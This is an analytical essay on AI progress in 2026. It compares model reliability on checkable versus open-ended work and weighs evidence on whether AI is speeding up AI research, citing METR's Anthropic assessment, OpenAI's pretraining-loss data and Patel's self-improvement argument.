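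The researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants. Requiring a correct answer every time, across repeated tries and variants, measures how far someone can rely on a model, whereas a single correct answer measures what it can do at its best. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across a family.

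Even small error rates matter in long tasks because errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes without a mistake only $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%, of the time. A person or model that noticed and corrected mistakes along the way would succeed much more often.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less there than with text. This fits the results on freelance work, since an architect's drawing or an animation is hard to get right if you can't see what is wrong with it. It also suggests that unclear goals don't fully explain why models fail at work. Counting mugs is a checkable task, so developers can train on it, and the part of the gap that comes from poor perception may close faster than the part that comes from poor judgement.

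Kelly and colleagues chose seed questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong in four tries, so the scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. But the questions a model fails are the ones that matter to anyone trusting it with important work, just as KataGo's failures with rings of stones mattered in Go.

Mollick (2026), who uses these models constantly, gives a more favourable account in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets that definition. In his experience, its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. This can be true in ordinary use even if researchers still find simple errors when they look for them.

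### Separate skills or a delay?

These results have two natural readings. The skills may be separate, so that a model can keep getting better at proofs and contests without getting much better at running a project. Or open-ended ability may follow checkable ability after a delay, in which case scores on real work should rise from today's levels.

The best evidence for separate skills comes from comparing models that are about equally good at checkable tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The newer versions of these models roughly tie on the overall index, yet were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. If a single general ability determined performance on both, their results on that work should have been close too.

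*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, so it isn't bad at open-ended work in general, but it did badly at software engineering. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which work one chooses, and "open-ended ability" is probably not a single skill.

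For the other reading, the useful comparison is between successive models from one company on the same test.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (automation rate) | Claude Opus 4.6: 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.8: 8.3% |
| Office tasks from Mercor | Claude Opus 5: 65.8% | Claude Opus 5.5: 73.5% |
| Epoch's own work | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: about 82% |
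| Epoch's own work | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |

Three of the four pairs improved, in some cases within weeks or months, but none of the comparisons is perfect. The freelance agents had better tools the second time, Mercor's gap is only slightly larger than chance could produce, and Epoch's two rounds may not have used identical tasks. The Astra row shows that a newer model isn't necessarily better at everything.

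Pass-or-fail tests can also hide progress for a long time and then exaggerate it. Suppose a client accepts a project only if it meets ten requirements, and an agent meets each one independently with probability $q$. The chance of acceptance is $q^{10}$. Raising $q$ from 69% to 83% raises that chance from about 2.5% to about 15.5%, which is close to the whole rise on the freelance index. At 95% per requirement, it would be 60%. Steady improvement on each requirement would therefore barely change the acceptance rate at first, then raise it quickly. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, so this isn't a forecast, but it is a reason not to treat a low acceptance rate as a sign that agents are far from producing acceptable work.

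I think the strict version of the first reading, that success on checkable tasks is no evidence of skill at other work, is hard to maintain after this year's results. But the rising scores don't establish transfer either, because over the same period developers gave models better tools and, as Xiaomi did, trained them directly on thousands of simulated workplaces. Models may have improved at office work because they practised it, rather than because skill carried over from mathematics.

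The two explanations predict different results on work that nobody has turned into training tasks. If the gains come from direct practice, they should appear where rubrics exist, and models should improve last at choosing a research question or noticing that a result is too odd to be true. If the gains come from general reasoning, those abilities should improve too, even without rubrics. Epoch's research tasks would be a good test, provided that their rubrics stay out of the training data.

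## The indirect route through AI research

If a system that is superhuman only at AI research can help build a more general successor, it may not matter much whether skill carries over from mathematics to office work. The more important question would be how good AI is at improving AI.

### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the fullest recent case for this route. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

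Patel's argument doesn't depend on today's models being general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". GPT-6 is a general-purpose model, so he means that it outperforms people at only a few kinds of work, mostly those with plenty of automatic measures of success.

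Patel then argues that AI research is one of those kinds. A researcher who changes how a model learns can train it and measure how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. He also thinks AI research rewards persisting and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, which models already do well in mathematics. His example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already identified its central component, attention, as a good way to pass information across long texts. The example benefits from hindsight, though, because nobody knows how many other promising combinations a persistent searcher would have had to test before finding the transformer.

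Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions. He replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. But an AI company will use a training recipe that nobody can explain, so testing thousands of guesses would be worth a lot to it.

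The last step leads from narrow skill to general ability. Methods invented for one narrow purpose have often worked much more widely. Researchers designed the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers got reasoning models working on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other things. Patel therefore expects AI that excels at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that would be about six times the past pace. The models at the end of such a year might do the video editor's job even though the models at the start couldn't.

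Most of Yudkowsky's case for foom rested on self-improvement of this kind.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

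| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024 – October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% |

METR presents the 80% figure as a guess. If it means that AI contributed 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI and 1.9 times with it.

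In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) argues that the twofold figure understates what AI is doing. Progress also depends on chips and data, which AI assistance doesn't supply, and each new idea is harder to find than the last. To double the overall pace, AI must therefore have multiplied the research work by much more than two. If the pace grows with the 0.4 power of research work, a number chosen only for illustration, doubling it takes $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7, times as much research work. But the same reasoning makes Patel's sixfold year look harder to reach, since it would take $6^{2.5}$, or about 88, times as much.

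The acceleration may have another explanation. The commenter nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the same kind of index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance for that, since coding agents were still poor. Anthropic's scores show one similar change of slope, in late 2025, and the reason may simply be that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

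METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. However, a late start on reasoning training could have the same effect without such growth. METR staff saw evidence that might settle the question, but outsiders can't evaluate it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

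Patel also cites figures on how much the companies use AI. The heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These numbers measure use, and Narayanan objected to reading Anthropic's chart as a sign of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that handing over a task isn't the same as automating it, and that automating many tasks doesn't automate the process that connects them or guarantee faster progress. He points to programming, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. This objection applies only partly to METR's estimate, because it measures the models the research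 produced.

Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to write down but essential. The account in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* fits this so far. It describes Claude as matching or outperforming skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but as having large gaps when it has to choose goals.

### What OpenAI's prediction loss measures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that bears more directly on Patel's claim that AI research is checkable. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress at this task is the key to understanding progress in AI.

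The score is called the *loss*, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. You give the model a passage it hasn't seen and record the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For $N$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

If a model gives the right token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 in four predictions, the loss is about 0.83. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score zero. The quantity $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens, here about 44%.

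OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the results, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

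GPT-4 therefore differs from a model that can do research mathematics by about seven percentage points of accuracy in guessing the next piece of code, plus whatever later training added.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one at the new rate. The ratio varies between about four and ten depending on how the lines are fitted.

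The sample of code was small, and Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase (2026), doubts this but points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the chart corrects for that.

Even if the curve is accurate, AI may not have caused the bend. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI may have fixed the problem and then used up a backlog of existing ideas. This explains the timing well, but it leads to a different prediction from Patel's. Once the backlog is gone, loss should go back to falling more slowly, whereas AI-driven research should keep up the pace or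 increase it.

### Wu's objection: who defines the measure?

Cindy Wu, who replied to Patel on X, thinks he skipped the hard part. Before AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that it can't raise by cheating, and Wu thinks turning vague goals into such scores is most of the work of building AGI. The research that is supposed to get AI past the problem of proxy measures has the same problem.

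Patel replies that prediction loss is already such a score. Pretraining works by reducing it, and it is very hard to fake if the text is new to the model. He also proposes measures that would apply to any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it could work out general relativity after reading only texts from before 1700.

Loss is indeed a good score, but for only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response from Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it doesn't register reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026) report the figures behind this:

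| OpenAI model | Prediction loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

An automated researcher working only to reduce loss would have chosen GPT-4.5 over o3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found a similar gap between loss and capability among open-weight models. At constant loss, their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

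Wu also asks where the training data will come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared text collections and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from model-generated text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field, so Patel thinks AI can do it too.

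That answer is fair for pretraining but weaker for reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with reliable checkers. Anthropic has thousands of such training environments, and Phoenix reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Repairing them later is the kind of costly fix that Wu warned about.

METR tested something very close to Wu's objection in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included a task where models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. If Wu is right that most of the work is inventing good measures, current models can't yet do most of it.

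### How far the loop would run

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed how much faster progress would go if AI became as good as the best AI researchers. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, unless AI companies slow down substantially.

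They disagree mainly about the *software-only singularity*, the idea that AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips and real-world data, because each generation makes better use of them than the last. This could produce something like ten years of progress in six months. The pace depends heavily on whether each round of research takes more or less time than the one before. In an invented example, each round doubles what AI can do with the same chips, and the first round takes six months. Ten rounds then take about 27 months if each is 20% shorter than the last, but 13 years if each is 20% longer because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

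METR's estimate can't distinguish these cases, since it covers a single speed-up of about twofold. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give the fast case high credence. Kokotajlo replies that full automation of AI research looks close, slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a lot once it happens. He also expects the weaknesses of current systems to disappear along the way, including how much experience they need to learn something. The two disagree less than it sounds, because Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong. One more doubling of the pace, with no backlog to explain it, might be enough.

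Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, by the end of 2027. That is close to one of the measures Patel proposes. If both of Erdil's forecasts are right, AI will master a wide range of games more than a decade before it can do most people's jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object even if the loop ran quickly. They think AI affects the world when organisations put it to use, which depends on regulation, safety and how fast institutions change, so faster research wouldn't bring the effects much sooner. This is a good objection to forecasts of sudden economic change, but it doesn't show that the systems would be incapable. AI companies can also use a better research model themselves as soon as they finish training it.

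### Do better research scores bring open-ended ability?

The weak point in Patel's argument is the step from better scores on research measures to better open-ended ability. If that step fails, AI could improve those scores very quickly and still produce systems that excel at scored work but can't edit a video.

The record so far mostly supports Patel. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at practically everything, including work that nobody scored, and as Raschka notes, loss still tracks how capable models seem in use. But the gains have been uneven. In METR's November tests, models were weaker at judgement than at coding, and they also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, when reasoning models sped up progress on three other measures. WeirdML gives models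 only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers hadn't focused on training for those conditions. So even within machine learning, a method that worked very well on several measures made little difference on one that developers weren't targeting.

The link between research scores and general ability also might not hold once AI agents do the research. It held when people chose which ideas to test. They tested relatively few, and they discarded some that raised a score for silly reasons. AI agents could test far more ideas and keep whatever scored best, which would make them more likely to select flukes and tricks.

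A company could test this directly by training two models with the same computing power, one using methods that people chose and the other using methods that AI agents found. It would then pick versions of the two models with the same loss and benchmark scores, and have experts compare them blind on open-ended work that neither was trained to do, such as editing a film. If the second model did worse, the automated search would have raised the scores more than it raised ability.

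OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in February 2026, but as of early December neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a matching change, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (2026). METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely moves, and the two needn't speed up together. If that is right, a lower loss should eventually show up elsewhere, and outsiders can look for it in tasks without a scoring program. METR could give its evaluation-design task to every new model, as long as developers don't train on it. The first time a model designed an evaluation that METR's researchers wanted to use, that would be evidence that open-ended ability was improving and that AI had started to do the part of AI research that Wu thinks is hardest.
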